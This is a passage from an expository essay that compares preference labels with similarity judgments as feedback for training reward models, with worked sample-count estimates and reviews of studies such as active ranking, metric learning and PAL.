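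The 11.4% probably underestimates how often values mattered, because people don't always say why they prefer something, and an answer that offends someone's values may strike them as unhelpful. Still, a reward model trained on these labels would learn mostly about general quality. If a developer wants to know people's values, it makes sense to ask about them separately.

A forced choice also doesn't show whether people find both outputs acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia rate answers as acceptable or not, with three people separately rating each of the three answers to a prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

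The researchers interpret this as several valid viewpoints coexisting, but the figure alone doesn't show that. People accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often don't object to the losing answer, which a preference label can't record.

### Similarity judgments share most of these faults

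People can just as easily lack opinions about similarity. Someone asked whether a leaf is more like a toaster or a lamp probably has no settled view but has to choose. People also construct similarity judgments on the spot, since the other items on the screen can change which two seem most alike. An odd-one-out question can't record that all three items are equally different, just as a preference label can't record that both outputs are fine.

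It is hard to say whether similarity judgments or preference labels are more stable. When Hebart and colleagues repeated odd-one-out questions after about a minute, people were at most 86% consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues measured changes in ratings, sometimes between sessions, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. A fair test would have the same people repeat both kinds of choice after the same interval.

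Fluency and formatting can't influence similarity judgments much when people compare short descriptions of actions instead of long answers. People may still mix several criteria, such as how serious two actions are and where they take place. Clear instructions reduce that problem, as Kim and colleagues found with everyday objects. Short questions are also cheaper to repeat as a check. At the estimates above, repeating a question about three actions costs 3 cents, compared with 34 cents for a pair of chatbot answers.

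Neither similarity judgments nor preference labels reliably reveal the reasons behind them. Yao and colleagues describe two people, from Singapore and China, who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. One mainly cared about accuracy and the other about public order. Both would give the same preference label, and someone judging the similarity of their answers might also treat them as identical. Yao and colleagues instead had people select and rank the values behind each answer, which takes more effort but records the difference.

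### When a similarity map pays for itself

If we already know how items relate to one another, we can work out one person's preferences from far fewer questions. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) uses the ideal point model, which places each person's ideal on the same map as the items. The person prefers whichever of two items is closer to that ideal.

Each preference label then shows which side of the line halfway between two items the person's ideal lies on, just as a triplet comparison does for a new item. The task is to find the region of the map that contains the ideal, because that region determines the person's ranking.

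The method takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those it has already ranked. It asks the person only when the halfway line crosses the region where their ideal could still be. Otherwise the earlier answers already determine the result. After k items, the chance that a given question is still open is on the order of d/k². There are k possible questions about the next item, so it needs on the order of d/k answers on average. Adding this up over n items gives

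$$d\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right) \approx d\log n.$$

Ordinary sorting takes on the order of n log n comparisons, or about 10,000 per person for 1,000 items, using base-2 logarithms. If the items lie in five dimensions, each person needs to make only about 50. As with placing a new item, the questions have to be adaptive, because randomly chosen questions would have to cover almost all 499,500 pairs.

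Fifty is too low because the formula leaves out a constant. A five-dimensional map of 1,000 items allows about 2.6 × 10²⁶ rankings, and distinguishing them takes at least 88 yes-or-no answers. In simulations with 100 items and no mistakes, the method never used more than twice the minimum. A more realistic figure for 1,000 items is therefore 90 to 180 comparisons, which still saves each person at least 9,800.

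The map requires about 34,500 triplet comparisons at dn log n with natural logarithms, or about 880,000 at the molecules' multiple of that figure. Dividing these totals by 9,800 gives the number of people needed to offset them, about 4 in the first case and 90 in the second.

| Triplet comparisons for the map | Pay at 5 seconds each | People needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 34,500 | $575 | 4 |
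| 880,000 | $14,700 | 90 |

Odd-one-out judgments would roughly halve the larger numbers, because each judgment gives two comparisons. But the example is only illustrative, and it favours similarity data in several ways.

A developer would train a reward model, which can use data on one person or item to make predictions about others, rather than ask each person to spend 14 hours sorting 1,000 items at five seconds per comparison. The saving over a reward model would be much smaller than the saving over sorting.

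People also make mistakes, and may repeat them when asked again, so Jamieson and Nowak check each uncertain comparison against several related ones. This takes on the order of d log² n answers and recovers only an approximate ranking. If 10% of answers are wrong, the example needs nearly 800 answers, ignoring constant factors.

They tested this version on people's similarity ratings of 100 sounds. It needed 14.5% of all possible comparisons (roughly 700) with a two-dimensional map and 18.5% (roughly 900) with a three-dimensional one. Sorting 100 items takes about 660 comparisons if every answer is correct, so with this few items the maps saved no comparisons. The resulting rankings got about 30% of the pairs wrong, compared with 21% to 23% for rankings read directly from the maps. The task was to rank sounds by their similarity to another sound, so it didn't test whether a similarity map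 can predict preferences.

### Actions that are alike but judged oppositely

The break-even calculation depends on the assumption that preferences follow the similarity dimensions, which can fail. For example, people might well rate borrowing a neighbour's bicycle with permission as very similar to taking it without asking, since both involve the same object, owner and ride. But nearly everyone would approve of the first and object to the second.

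Suppose the two actions are 0.1 apart on the map, and a person's ideal is 2 units from borrowing. Taking the bicycle can be at most 2.1 units from the ideal. With the logistic link, the highest possible probability that the person prefers borrowing is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.1^2 - 2^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.41}} \approx 0.60.$$

The model therefore predicts that at least 40% of people with such an ideal would prefer the theft. While the map is fixed, more preference labels can move the ideal but can't separate the two actions.

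If the map contains a dimension for permission, giving that dimension more weight can solve the problem. Stretching it tenfold puts the actions 1 unit apart. If the ideal is still 2 units from borrowing, and borrowing lies directly between the ideal and the other action, the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99%. But stretching can't help if the map puts both actions at the same point. That could easily happen if permission has little effect on similarity judgments, because map-fitting methods tend to drop minor dimensions.

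Data on colour preferences can test whether weights need to change. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) used data from 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours. The researchers described each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. This colour space is designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

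Learning new weights for the three dimensions from the preference data predicted preferences markedly better than keeping those distances fixed. Lightness dominated the learned weights, so two colours that look quite different could be almost equally attractive. The result supports a weaker version of the assumption, in which preferences depend on the same dimensions as similarity but with different weights. Colours are a simple case, though, and the three dimensions were known beforehand. For moral actions, people may care about a dimension that hardly affects their similarity judgments.

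Indirect evidence suggests that this problem extends to values. In their work on value representations, Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the effects of training from the similarity between written descriptions of two values. The correlation was only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the method based on the model's activations. A language model produced the similarity scores, so human judgments might do better, but the result is a reason to be wary of asking people to compare names or definitions of values. Descriptions of concrete behaviour would probably work better, because a similar method based on examples of behaviour did much better than one based on definitions.

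A person's ideal may also differ between topics. Yao and colleagues found that, on average, people gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but much less in questions about personal life choices. If ideals do differ in this way, each topic needs its own set of preference labels, which reduces the saving from a shared map.

### Learning the weights from preference labels

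If researchers have to learn the weights from preferences anyway, they may not need separate similarity judgments. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) describes a preference label as a triplet comparison whose reference item, the person's ideal, is unknown. A preference for x over y means that x is closer to that ideal. Each label contains less information than an ordinary triplet comparison because researchers have to infer the reference too, but preference labels are much easier to get.

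Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, estimate one person's ideal and weights together. They start with a list of known features for each item. A table of weights, M, determines how much each feature matters and how features interact. For example, a shoe buyer may accept a cheap material at $50 but not at $200. If u is the person's ideal, the difference between the squared distances of items i and j is

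$$x_i^\top M x_i - x_j^\top M x_j - 2(x_i - x_j)^\top M u.$$

The term that involves only the ideal, $u^\top M u$, appears in both distances and cancels. If we replace −2Mu with a single unknown v, the expression contains no products of unknowns, which makes the best fit much easier to find. We can then compute the ideal from v and M.

Canal and colleagues extend this to many people who share the same weights but have different ideals. The table M contains d(d+1)/2 distinct weights, and each ideal contains d numbers. With K people, the average number of measurements needed from each is at least

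$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2K}.$$

| Features | People | Measurements per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 5.15 |
| 100 | 1 | 5,150 |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 105 |

When enough people take part, learning the shared weights adds very little to the number of measurements needed to find their ideals. These counts are minimums for exact measurements of the difference in distance. Researchers need more yes-or-no answers than that, but the number grows with d and K in almost the same way. The items also have to be varied enough, and with 100 features, researchers need at least 5,151 of them.

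If good features already exist, 100 people can reveal how much five of them matter while answering questions about their own preferences, so collecting another 34,500 answers for a similarity map, let alone 880,000, would be hard to justify. In the colour data, shared weights were slightly better than individual ones when each person had compared fewer than 20 pairs. With more data, individual weights did better, so people also differ in which features matter to them.

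PAL goes further and learns the features too, starting from the lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces for each output. A small network converts these lists into positions on a map. PAL also learns a few typical ideals, called prototypes, and represents each person as a mixture of them:

$$a = \sum_{k} w_k\,p_k.$$

Here p_k is a prototype and w_k is its weight in the person's ideal, with the weights summing to 1. For a new person, PAL keeps the map and prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, which takes relatively few labels. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version that scores each output by its dot product with the person's ideal rather than by its distance from it.

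On Pick-a-Pic, PAL's small network came within a percentage point of a reward model that required retraining about a billion parameters. On newer test pairs that did not overlap with the training data, PAL scored two points higher. Neither model used human similarity judgments.

The evidence that PAL captures differences between people is weaker. When Chen and colleagues added colour filters to the pictures to create two groups with opposite tastes, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared preference. But on the real choices between summaries, accuracy barely changed with the number of prototypes, at 59.3% with one, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. The researchers attribute this to instructions that made annotators judge alike. If they are right, labels collected for high agreement are a poor source for learning how people differ.

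Learning from preferences also gives weight only to distinctions that affect the preferences in the data. If nobody has compared two chatbot answers that differ in whether someone gave permission, the labels can't show that permission matters. Similarity judgments might reveal that dimension beforehand, but only if people notice it when they compare actions. Asking people for preferences between actions that differ in permission would test more directly whether it matters.

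The robot experiments by Bobu and colleagues come closest to comparing the two approaches directly, and they favoured similarity judgments. In the simulations, however, the same four features determined both the simulated person's similarity judgments and the rewards, so preferences followed the similarity dimensions by design. With real people, the advantage was much smaller, though still statistically significant. The researchers attribute the smaller advantage partly to the difficulty of comparing robot movements on a screen. People's similarity judgments and preferences may also have depended on slightly different features.
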